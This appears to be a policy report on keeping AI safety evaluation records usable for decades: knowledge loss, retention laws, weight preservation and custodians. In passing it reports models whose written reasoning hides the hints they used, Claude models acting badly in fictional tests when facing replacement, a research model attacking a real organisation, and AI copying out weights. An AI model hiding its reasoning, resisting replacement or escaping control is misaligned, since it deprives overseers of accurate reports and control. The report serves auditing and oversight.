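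Judging odd transcripts also depends on unwritten knowledge. A sentence that looks sinister in 2046 may have been a verbal habit of every model in the same family, which any tester in 2026 would have ignored. Worked examples help more than a written guide, such as fifty transcripts that experienced readers argued over, with each reader's verdict and reasons.

The reasons for thresholds and dropped tests are the easiest knowledge to write down and perhaps the most likely to be lost, as the reasons behind nuclear plant designs were. Managers might have set the threshold at 45 percent because security staff estimated that real attacks become practical around there, or because the previous model scored 43 and nobody wanted to delay a release. A developer may drop a test because it is broken, too expensive or too embarrassing, and the file list looks the same in each case.

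People leave some of these reasons unwritten on purpose. A manager who expects a lawsuit, for example, may prefer to explain a decision by phone. Interviews and training won't fix that, but a company could require somebody to write down the reasons for a release decision and sign them before it counts as approved.

### How long the people stay

AI developers don't generally publish how quickly their safety staff leave, so the public evidence is mostly individual departures. Developers can also lose a whole team at once. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to work on controlling much more capable AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned.

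For a twenty-year archive, the exact rate matters less than one might think. Suppose six people ran an evaluation and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. After twenty years, the chance that at least one of them is still at the company is

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁶ ≈ 0.54

At 15 percent a year it falls to 21 percent, and at 30 percent it falls to about 0.5 percent. Archivists should therefore assume that nobody will be there to ask, even at a company with loyal staff.

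The rate at which staff leave matters much more in the first few years, because it determines how long there is to collect what they know. If 10 percent leave each year, half the team has gone after six and a half years, but at 30 percent this takes less than two years, which is not much longer than a typical model stays in service. Former employees can still answer questions, but many will work for competitors or have signed confidentiality agreements.

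### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it captures best | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit interviews | What a leaver knows and is willing to share | Hidden ingredients, and questions nobody thinks to ask | Los Alamos has made over 100 recordings but reports no measure of their use |
| Decision logs | Reasons and rejected options | Skill, and reasons that people want to hide | The benefits to the next warhead are still a forecast |
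| Overlapping staff | Skill and judgement | Everything, once the chain breaks | Long practice at Los Alamos, without a comparison group |
| Rehearsals from the archive | Gaps that nobody had noticed | Whatever everybody still takes for granted | Indirect: Fogbank's pilot plant and reruns of public AI tests |

Most of the evidence on the first three comes from Los Alamos's own magazine, and the laboratory has an interest in presenting them well. Over eight years, a team there has recorded more than 100 employees' accounts of their technical work, or about one a month. Many of those employees were close to retirement. Ron Cosimi, a former nuclear test director, told Gibson that knowledge used to pass "from one brain to another" and that much of it is now gone. AI engineers tend to leave much earlier in their careers, sometimes on bad terms, so it would be safer to interview them at the end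 of each important evaluation, with the transcripts in front of them, than on their last day.

Decision logs take little effort to keep. An entry for the 45 percent threshold would give the date, the other values that managers considered, why they rejected each one, who disagreed, and what evidence would have changed the decision. Los Alamos engineers working on a new warhead, the W93, are documenting their decisions in a similar way and expect this to save time on the next warhead, though they can't yet know whether it will. The laboratory also estimates that a curated package of material saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching, but that figure comes from the team that helped build the package.

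Having experienced staff work alongside their replacements is probably the best way to pass on skill, but it takes a lot of time. Los Alamos runs a three-year course in which 10 to 15 weapons scientists study for up to 20 hours a week, or close to 3,000 hours each. No AI developer will commit that much time to test methods that may be obsolete before the course ends. Pairing a newcomer with an experienced tester for one evaluation is more realistic, and the newcomer's questions are worth saving because later readers will probably have the same ones. But this method relies on an unbroken chain of people, so skill built up over decades can be lost if a company closes.

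In a rehearsal, outsiders redo an old evaluation using only the archive, without help from the original team. They might have to recalculate the 41 percent, regrade some transcripts, explain the threshold and, if the model still runs, repeat part of the test. They list every question they would have asked the team, and afterwards the team answers each one in writing and adds the answers to the archive. The first rehearsal should take place within months, while the team and the model are both still available.

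Only a rehearsal has much chance of exposing a hidden ingredient like Fogbank's impurity. When work at the pilot plant resumed, NNSA learned that certain techniques strongly affected the material's quality, and it might have learned more if it had done all the work it planned. Batzner and colleagues similarly exposed hidden faults by rerunning public AI tests.

Two rehearsals also allow a rough estimate of how many gaps remain. Suppose one outsider finds 12 gaps and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 8 are the same. The estimated total is

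12 × 10 / 8 = 15

and they have found 14 of them between them. If only 4 had been the same, the estimate would be 30, with 12 still undiscovered. This is the method that ecologists use to count fish by catching, marking and recatching them. It will come out too low here, because two people in 2027 share many assumptions that a reader in 2046 won't, so the archive should repeat the exercise every five years or so.

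A rehearsal can also test judgement, if the scoring allows for chance. Suppose two experienced readers each flag 20 of 100 transcripts as suspicious, and 15 are the same, so they agree on 90 of the 100. An outsider using the written guide also flags 20 but shares only five with the first reader, so those two agree on 70. Flagging 20 at random would produce agreement on 68 on average, so the outsider has learned almost nothing from the guide.

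### Agents' working logs

AI agents now do a growing share of the research at the leading developers, and their work leaves a much fuller record than a person's does. If an agent tunes the scaffold for an evaluation, its log can contain every setting it tried, every error and a written reason for each change. A human tester would forget most of the failed attempts within a week. Agent logs therefore improve the record of the trial runs that evaluators tend to neglect.

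The record of an agent's actions is more trustworthy than its written reasoning, provided that separate software captured the actions. The reasoning is much weaker evidence of why the agent did something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so an outside tester's log of those providers' models never contained the original.

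People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons, so unreliability doesn't justify discarding an agent's written reasoning. An auditor can treat it as a lead to check against the agent's actions. While the model is still available, the developer can also test the reasons behind important choices. If an agent wrote that it dropped a scaffold because the scaffold was slow, the developer can replay that step with the running times changed to make the scaffold look fast. If the agent still drops it nearly every time, speed was probably not the reason.

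The logs also leave out whatever the humans never told the agent. They include an instruction to "drop task 112" but not the meeting that led to it. And nobody will want to read millions of words to find the six decisions that mattered, so the short decision log is still necessary. An agent could draft it from the working logs, and the person responsible could correct and sign it.

Handing the work to agents also moves some of the tacit knowledge into them. If a model is unusually good at getting other models to perform, that skill is in its weights and becomes unavailable when the provider retires the model, typically much sooner than a person would retire. A developer that keeps the weights could in principle run the same agent on the old files in 2046. But the agent would have no memory of the project beyond the log, so it could only guess if an auditor asked why it had made some choice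 in 2026.

Agents may be most useful as the outsiders in a rehearsal. A developer could give a fresh agent only the archive, ask it to reproduce the 41 percent, and repeat this for every important evaluation at little cost. An agent that gets stuck has found a gap, but one that succeeds is less informative, because a model from 2026 has already learned what a system prompt is and may fill in a missing explanation without noticing. Developers would still need a few rehearsals with people from outside the field, ideally people who ask a lot of basic questions.

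## What the law requires to be kept

Rehearsals, interviews and decision logs all depend on a developer willing to let others check its work. A developer that is unwilling, or short of money, may keep only what the law requires. The longest retention period in the main European and American AI rules is ten years. If an auditor asked in 2046 about a model released in 2026, the last of these duties would have expired a decade earlier.

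### The duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two retention rules for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, requires the provider to keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service. These are the technical documentation, the quality management system documents, records of any changes approved or decisions issued by outside certifiers, and the declaration that the system conforms to EU law. The second, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

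Neither rule applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems, but a July amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards that providers will follow.

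A different part of the Act, on general-purpose AI, covers the large models behind chatbots. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives their developers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the Code's two main promises to keep records, Measures 10.1 and 9.4, which apply only to the most advanced models. A third, in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), covers earlier versions of a model's documentation. On this point, the Code is stricter than NIST's draft.

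California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they place the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws let a developer black out parts of the safety documents it must publish if it keeps the unredacted information for five years.

| Duty | What to keep | Minimum period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
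| AI Act, Article 18 | Specified documents on high-risk systems | Ten years from market placement or entry into service | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months | Same dates |
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in larger systems, its evaluations and its safeguards | Ten years from market placement | Voluntary, since July 2025 |
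| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Information gathered on serious incidents | Five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | Voluntary, since July 2025 |
| EU Code, transparency Measure 1.1 | Earlier versions of model documentation | Ten years from market placement | Voluntary, since July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Information blacked out of published safety documents | Five years | In force since 1 January 2026 |
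| New York, RAISE Act | Information blacked out of published safety documents | Five years | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The two state duties require a developer to keep only the information it blacks out of what it publishes. Suppose the developer in the 41 percent example publishes a summary that gives the success rate but blacks out the 45 percent threshold. It has to keep the threshold for five years, but not the 2,000 transcripts. If it blacked out nothing, neither duty would require it to keep anything. The wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) doesn't say when the five years start, and New York copied that wording almost exactly.

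### The rule New York dropped

New York nearly had a much better rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". A third party would need the tasks, the scaffold, the settings and the grader's instructions to repeat the 41 percent evaluation, so the developer would have had to keep most of what the auditor wants, but not the transcripts.

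Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Polk (2026). They did so in an amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeals and replaces the December text and omits its requirement for replicable test records.

| | December 2025 text | March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Enough for a third party to repeat the tests | No requirement |
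| Safety documents | The full protocol, with the date of every revision | Only what the developer blacked out |
| Period | As long as the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Meaning of "deploy" | Includes the developer's own use, apart from developing and testing models | Only making the model available to others |
| Buyer of all rights to the model | Takes over the duties | No such rule |
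| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The December text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so on a literal reading New York required replicable test records for eight days, until Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

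Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues report in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* that some safety advocates complained the deal watered the act down. They were right about record-keeping. Even the small duty that remains, to keep the unredacted information, has no obvious penalty. The attorney general can fine a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework, but losing the unredacted information is not among the listed violations.

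The state office that administers the act may add reporting and publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. It could use this power to collect some of the missing material itself, but the power doesn't explicitly cover what developers keep.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so this route depends on the courts. Congress could act directly, and a House draft from June would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them and create a federal power to block unsafe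 models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and the states are going ahead with their own laws. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal for large developers in November and that an Illinois law starts in 2027. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

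An archive would lose little from pre-emption at present, because the California and New York duties are so small. It would lose more if a state revived something like New York's December text. A three-year suspension also does more damage to record-keeping than to most other duties, because a company that resumes incident reporting in 2030 still can't recover the files it deleted in 2028.

### Stored, but not necessarily usable

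None of the duties in the first table includes a test of whether anyone can open or understand the records. Article 18 requires documents to be "at the disposal" of the authorities. A regulator could argue that a database nobody can open is not at its disposal, but the rule isn't in force yet, so no court has decided. The Code's transparency chapter goes a little further. Signatories promise to check their documentation for quality and integrity and to protect it from unintended alterations, and the chapter encourages them to follow established technical standards. A developer could reasonably read that as a reason to use hashes. But the wording seems aimed at accidental changes, and the auditor also has to worry about a developer deliberately rewriting its own file.

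A bigger weakness is that Measure 10.1 covers descriptions rather than transcripts. Three pages describing the method and result of the 41 percent evaluation might well satisfy it. But the auditor found the missing files, the leaked answers and the grader's errors by reading transcripts, and a description would not have included faults that the developer hadn't noticed.

The Code expects evaluations to be reproducible when developers run them. One way to show this is to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, enough of the data, code and test environment to reproduce the results. A developer could do that in 2026, delete its own copies in 2027, and keep only its description of the evaluation until 2036.

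Measure 10.1 also calls for signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, which would include the memo that relied on the 41 percent. These decisions are in a separate list after the ten-year promise, and that list has no retention period. Signatories don't have to keep this information in one place and may put it together when the AI Office asks. That may be harmless after a year, but after ten it would mean searching the files of people who have left, much as the owners of American nuclear plants had to do at about $300,000 per system.

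Measure 9.4 protects the information a developer gathers about an incident, but only after somebody has noticed the incident. According to one of the Code's recitals, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer finds out, so developers need to document things beforehand. But no measure sets a minimum retention period for ordinary test logs. Anthropic's January break-in came to light about seven months later, in August. Article 19 would not have covered those test runs, but a company that kept all its logs for only the six months it requires would have deleted the transcripts about a month before the discovery.

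### Weights and unreleased models

No rule in the first table requires a developer to keep a model's weights. Ku and Siddiqui point out that Articles 18 and 19 don't oblige anyone to keep the original model running or even stored. Measure 10.1 covers a description of the architecture but not the weights. The two state laws mention weights only in connection with theft and tampering, and deleting a model also prevents its theft. A developer could meet every duty in the table and leave nobody able to rerun a test. Cost is a poor reason not to keep the weights, since even the pessimistic estimate for storing a trillion-weight model indefinitely was $73,000.

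The gap is worse for models that a developer never releases. The ten years in Measure 10.1 start on the day the model goes on the market. If a developer trains a model in 2027, uses it for two years to write code and run experiments, and then replaces it without ever selling access, the ten years never begin. According to a recital to the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether a model that helps to build the next product is essential to it.

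Article 18 is better on this point because its period can also start when a provider puts a system into service, which under the Act includes the provider's own use. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and a model that does AI research internally for its developer would not normally qualify.

In California and New York, a large developer's published framework must cover the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. The state learns what the developer concluded, but the five-year rule doesn't cover the tests behind those conclusions, because it applies only to documents that the developer publishes, and the summaries are confidential. New York's December text would have closed much of this gap by counting a developer's own use as deployment.

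A retention period that starts when a model goes on the market never starts for an unreleased model, such as the research model in Anthropic's July report that attacked a real organisation. A simple fix would be to start the period when a developer finishes training a model or first uses it for real work, whichever comes first, and to restart it if the model later goes on sale.

### If the provider closes

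Article 18 contains the only duty in the first table with a provision for bankruptcy. Each EU country must decide how the documents will stay available to its authorities if a provider based there goes bankrupt or stops trading before the ten years are over. The same applies to an authorised representative, the firm within the EU that acts for a foreign provider. Records could therefore be well protected in one country and poorly protected in another. The provision covers only the documents listed in Article 18, so the logs under Article 19 have no such protection.

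For general-purpose models, the Act's most useful protection is Article 54, which generally requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative. The representative must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. For the most advanced models, this includes a description of the evaluations and their results. If an American developer collapsed in 2031, a firm in Dublin or Brussels might still have the file. The copy would be kept separately from the developer's servers, but it would still depend on the developer's money because the developer pays the representative.

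The Code doesn't cover what happens to a signatory's promises when the signatory closes. Under New York's final act, a "frontier developer" is someone who trained a model or began to, so a company that only buys the model at a bankruptcy sale does not inherit the duty to keep records. Large developers do have to file a statement of who owns them and renew it when a model changes owners. An auditor could use those statements to trace where a model went, even if the records did not go with it.

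### What other industries have to keep

Several older industries have stricter rules. The comparison below uses the NRC's rules for American nuclear plants, European aviation rules, the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 for broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their customers.

| Records | How long | In what condition |
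|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (US) | Until the regulator ends the plant's licence, unless another rule sets a period | Legible, accurate and complete for the whole period |
| Aircraft designs (EU) | As long as regulators need them to keep the aircraft airworthy | Available to the regulator |
| Clinical trials (EU) | 25 years after the trial ends | Complete and legible for the whole period, with every change traceable |
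| Broker-dealers (US) | Three or six years for most records; the life of the firm and its successors for minute books | Protected against undetected changes, and available in a form that people can read |

The clinical trial rule is probably the best model for AI evaluations. People rely on both trials and safety evaluations when deciding whether to release a product, and the harm may appear many years later. The sponsor of a trial has to name the people responsible for the archive, and anyone who acquires the file takes over the duty to keep it. Under the same rule, the records of an AI evaluation that ended in March 2026 would have to last until 2051, so the auditor in 2046 could read them.

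A retention period that follows the life of the product is longer than a fixed one for aircraft, which may fly for decades, but it can be shorter for AI models. At the median model life of 16.4 months, New York's "deployed plus five years" would have come to about 6.4 years, well short of the Code's ten. Published weights, however, may stay in use for decades. A sensible rule would require records to be kept for a fixed period from release or until a few years after the last known use, whichever ends later.

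The nuclear example also shows that a rule may not be enough. Since 1970, the NRC's quality standards have required plants to keep records of safety-related work identifiable and retrievable, but plants still lost track of their design bases.

In September 2022, the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms a combined $1.1 billion or more for failing to keep business messages that staff sent on personal phones. The SEC did not have to show that the messages contained anything improper. An AI developer that loses its evaluation transcripts currently faces no comparable penalty.

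### Minimums that become maximums

Records managers often complain that organisations treat a minimum retention period as a maximum. Someone need only enter the legal minimum into the storage software as a deletion date, and ten years later the files disappear without anyone deciding that they should. The company's lawyers may welcome this, because an old file is more likely to help an opponent than the company. An unrealistically short minimum can therefore be worse than none if it gives a company that had no deletion schedule a reason to adopt one.

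There are still reasonable arguments for short retention periods. Old transcripts contain working attack methods, and the longer a company stores them, the more likely they are to be stolen. A store with a 1 percent chance of leaking each year has about a 0.5 percent chance of leaking over six months and about a 22 percent chance over 25 years. Many logs also contain personal data, which privacy law may require the company to delete. The staff costs of keeping records longer would be harder for small developers to bear than for OpenAI or Google.

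Long retention periods may also discourage candour. A manager who expects a lawsuit already has a reason to explain a decision by phone, and would have a stronger one if a rule kept memos available to opposing lawyers for 25 years. The SEC's cases show how easily business conversations move to channels where nobody keeps a record, although convenience probably explains much of that.

These arguments are strongest for raw transcripts and weakest for the core of a record, which includes the table of per-task results, the list of runs, the grader's instructions and the threshold with its date. These items contain no attack methods, usually contain no personal data, and take up almost no space. A law could require the core to be kept for 25 years and transcripts for a shorter period, perhaps ten years, and require a named person to approve each deletion. Decision memos belong in the core despite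 the worry about candour, because even a bland memo with a date and a signature is much better evidence than none.

A large developer could make a 25-year retention period enforceable without a new law by writing it into the safety framework it publishes. California and New York both require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and New York's attorney general can fine those that don't. The developer could still change the period later, but it would have to publish the change within 30 days and give a reason.

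## Who holds the records when institutions change

A developer whose safety framework sets a 25-year retention period for records may not last that long. Since 2024, a large AI developer has become part of another company, two governments have given their AI testing bodies new names and priorities, and a well-known research institute has closed.

### Where the records went

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models (Condon and O'Brien, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, 2026). Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 11 (Nolan, *X-odus*, 2026). In May Musk wrote that xAI, then about three years old, "will be dissolved as a separate company" (quoted in China Daily, *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company*, 2026). SpaceX does not appear to have said publicly who now keeps xAI's evaluation records.

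Some of these records may be safe for now because of an unrelated scandal. In January, after Grok produced sexual images of women and children, the European Commission ordered Musk's social network, X, to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. This extended an earlier order about X's algorithms, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive. Such an order overrides a company's deletion schedule, but it comes only after something has gone wrong. This one will expire unless the Commission extends it again, and because it was addressed to X, it may not cover tests that xAI ran before it supplied the model.

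Lawsuits also oblige companies to keep relevant evidence. On the day SpaceX announced the purchase, OpenAI (2026) asked a Texas court to act against xAI, which was suing it and Apple. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, alleging that xAI had directed staff to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically. Seven months later, in a different case, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence, as Welch (2026) reported in *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*. Both accusations come from an opponent in court and prove nothing by themselves, but an archive cannot preserve discussions that are automatically deleted within a week.

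The xAI case also shows that records relevant to one company can be held by others. The judge refused to exclude Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails from the evidence, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk's attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026). An archivist who copied only xAI's servers could therefore miss relevant records.

The two government bodies changed less. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security, and no longer on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on voluntary standards and on being industry's contact point in government. Both stayed in the same departments, so their files did not need a new owner. Neither government seems to have explained what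 happened to the files on work it dropped. Those files are at some risk, like the Apollo tapes after NASA had finished with them.

The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI and other threats to humanity, in April 2024 after 19 years. One of its researchers, Anders Sandberg, wrote a final report on its history, and its published papers are still easy to find. The fate of its internal files is not publicly known. The institute did not test commercial models, so an auditor has probably lost little. An auditor can also still ask the university about the files, whereas a start-up that closes usually leaves nobody who can answer such questions.

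### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise to preserve old models. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of models it deploys for "significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also write a post-deployment report that includes an interview with the model about its development and use and any preferences the model has about future models. Anthropic promises to record these preferences but does not commit to acting on them.

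Anthropic's reasons for promising to keep its models' weights have little to do with audits, so the promise leaves out much of what an auditor needs. Some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped they would find retirement less alarming if it kept their weights. It also mentioned users who were attached to particular models, research on older models and, most speculatively, the models' own welfare.

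| Item | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Weights of released models | To keep them for at least the company's lifetime |
| Weights of unreleased models | The same, if their internal use was "significant", which it does not define |
| Rejected versions and training checkpoints | Nothing specific |
| Tokenizer and software to run the model | Nothing specific |
| Post-deployment report | To write it and keep it with the weights, but not to publish it |
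| Evaluation transcripts and release decisions | Nothing in this commitment |
| Preservation after the company closes | To "try to find a way", for the weights only |
| Proof to outsiders that the weights survive | Nothing |

The second row matters for the unreleased research model that attacked a real organisation during a test. If Anthropic had used that model only for research and testing, the company could reasonably decide that the use was not significant and delete the weights without breaking its commitment.

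Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, promises to keep model weights for the company's lifetime and to "try to find a way" to keep them after it closes. It makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal order to delete the weights. The promise to try is better than no promise, but it names no successor and sets aside no money. The company's lifetime may also be shorter than it sounds. If xAI had made the same promise when it started, a strict reading would have let it lapse after about three years, even though SpaceX, which took over xAI, had plenty of money to keep the files.

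An outsider could check on the weights without seeing them. Suppose an auditor collects reference answers to 100 private questions while a model is still on sale. Each year for the next twenty years, the auditor sends Anthropic five of the questions and compares the new answers with the old ones. A match would be stronger evidence that the weights exist and that somebody can still run them than a signed statement that the files are on a disk.

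Keeping a model available is more useful to outsiders than keeping its weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and that it is not committing to do the same for every model. The cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number of models served. Researchers can still ask Opus 3 questions that nobody thought of in 2024, but the models that most need an audit are unlikely to be the ones people like most.

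The interviews probably have less value as evidence, because they record what a model wrote when its maker questioned it. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement and included requests that Anthropic standardise the process and give more help to users who would miss the model. An auditor would learn more from Anthropic's analysis of how people had used the model, which the company plans to keep in the same report as the interview.

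One serious objection to promising preservation at all is that a developer should be free to delete a dangerous model. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a model that turns out, months after its release, to be extremely good at something like designing biological weapons. Thieves might steal the stored weights, or an AI might copy them out. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases partly answers this objection, though its only example is a legal requirement. Keeping the copy offline would also remove much of the risk. But a developer could also delete weights to destroy evidence, so somebody outside the company should agree to the deletion first, and testers should save reference answers beforehand.

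Other large developers do not appear to have published anything comparable. LatestLY reported that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its chatbot in 2025, Sam Altman wrote on social media that the company would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians. His remark was informal and did not say how long the weights would be kept or under what conditions. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks whether the company keeps or deletes the weights of retired models, and whether it documents how they behaved. These are fair questions that a short written policy would answer.

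Developers that publish their weights have less need to promise to preserve them, because thousands of people hold copies. But none of those people is obliged to keep a copy, and none has the developer's transcripts.

Companies can also weaken their voluntary promises. A July 2026 study by the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had loosened important safety commitments as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic ranked first, with a C+.

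### Mergers and bankruptcies

When one company buys another outright, it normally gets the files and takes on the legal duties attached to them. The records are at risk later, when the buyer moves them to its own systems and applies its own deletion schedule to files that none of its staff recognise. In other sales, the buyer takes only the assets listed in the contract. That list would include an AI developer's weights, code and customer contracts, but it might omit old evaluation logs. The buyer may prefer to leave the logs behind, since they could become evidence against a model it now sells.

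A solvent buyer may still stop providing access to the records it acquires. *The CLOCKSS Archive* (Van Dyck, 2018) describes an example from scholarly publishing. SAGE, a large publisher, acquired a group of journals from Libertas Academica, then decided to stop publishing 21 of them and to stop providing access to their old articles. Readers kept that access only because a separate archive, CLOCKSS, had copies, which it opened in December 2017.

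Bankruptcy is harsher because the court or the creditors put someone in charge whose job is to raise money for the people the company owes. In many American cases this person is called a trustee. Suppose the developer in the 41 percent example fails in March 2031. The trustee sells the weights to a competitor within weeks because they are valuable. Nobody buys the 2,000 transcripts, which sit in a cloud account with a monthly bill. American law lets a trustee abandon property that is a burden or worth very little, after giving notice. If nobody objects, the trustee stops paying and the cloud company eventually deletes the account, even though nobody has broken a rule or wanted to hide anything.

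The law gives more protection to patients' files when an American hospital goes bankrupt. If there isn't enough money to store the files for the required period, the trustee must advertise that unclaimed files will be destroyed after 365 days and try to contact each patient and insurer. The trustee must then offer any unclaimed files to the relevant federal agencies before destroying them, though no agency has to accept them. Congress could extend this procedure to AI safety records with a few changes, such as naming one agency that must accept the core of the record.

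A company's collapse occasionally makes more evidence public than the company would have released. Enron, an American energy trader, went bankrupt in 2001 amid a huge accounting fraud. In 2003, the federal energy regulator investigating the company published a large collection of its emails, and researchers still use about half a million of them. A small AI developer that runs out of money would attract much less interest than Enron, which was one of the most famous failures in business history and was already under investigation.

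A developer can prepare for all this cheaply while it is financially healthy. It can give a copy of its records to an outside body that owns the copy, so that a bankruptcy trustee cannot sell or abandon it. If the developer also sets up an endowment to pay for storage, a separate trust should hold the money, because creditors can claim money in the company's own accounts. Any contract to sell a model should require the buyer to take the safety records as well.

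### Five possible custodians

| Custodian | When outsiders get the records | Who pays | Independence from the developer | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | When it agrees, or a court or regulator orders it | The developer | None | Sale, bankruptcy or quiet deletion |
| An escrow agent | When a condition in the contract is met | The developer or its customers | Moderate, while the fees keep coming | Unpaid fees, a disputed condition or an incomplete deposit |
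| A consortium archive | When its board votes to open them | Its members | Good, if developers can't control the vote | Members leave, or protect each other |
| A regulator | When its staff need them | Taxpayers or industry fees | Good, but it may have approved the release itself | New priorities, or it never asked for the right files |
| A national archive | After a date or review set by law | Taxpayers | Very good | It never receives them, or can't handle the formats |

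Escrow is a common commercial service in the software industry. A business that depends on a program has the maker deposit the source code with a neutral agent, who gives the code to the business if the maker closes or stops supporting the program. An escrow contract for AI records could name a regulator or a university as the recipient.

The condition for releasing the records needs careful wording, because American courts often refuse to enforce a contract term triggered only by a company's bankruptcy filing. A condition such as "the developer has failed to answer a records request for 60 days" is probably safer. Someone also has to test the deposits. An escrow agent who stores a sealed drive for ten years without opening it may discover that the developer left out the grader's instructions only after the people who could supply them have left.

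CLOCKSS (Controlled Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe) is the best working model of a consortium. Publishers and research libraries started it in 2006 to protect online journals. CLOCKSS (2022) reported 491 participating publishers, 300 supporting libraries and more than 51 million articles, stored at 12 academic institutions around the world. Different administrators manage the copies, and software continually checks them against each other. Readers cannot see the material until a trigger event, such as a journal disappearing from the web. The board then votes to open it, and the archive copies it to designated hosts (Reich and Rosenthal, 2008, *Dark Archive to Open Access*).

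Two features of CLOCKSS are worth copying. The first is that publishers and libraries share its funding and governance. Publishers pay a yearly fee and a charge for each item, libraries make voluntary contributions, and each side has half the seats on the board, as Craig Van Dyck, then CLOCKSS's director, told The Scholarly Kitchen (2018). The archive therefore loses very little if one publisher fails. The second is its plan for closure. A committee of its board spent months considering how the organisation might end, from financial trouble to changes in society. Four of the twelve sites, in the United States, Germany, Britain and Canada, then agreed to take over if CLOCKSS closes. An outside certification process had prompted CLOCKSS to strengthen that plan.

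A consortium for AI records would have a harder job than CLOCKSS. When CLOCKSS opens a journal, anyone can read it, and the publisher had wanted readers anyway. Developers do not want competitors to read their transcripts, and some transcripts would be dangerous in public, so the board would have to open files to one auditor at a time. If developers held half the seats, as publishers do at CLOCKSS, they could block a vote that might embarrass one of them. Giving them a third of the seats would keep them involved without letting them stop an audit.

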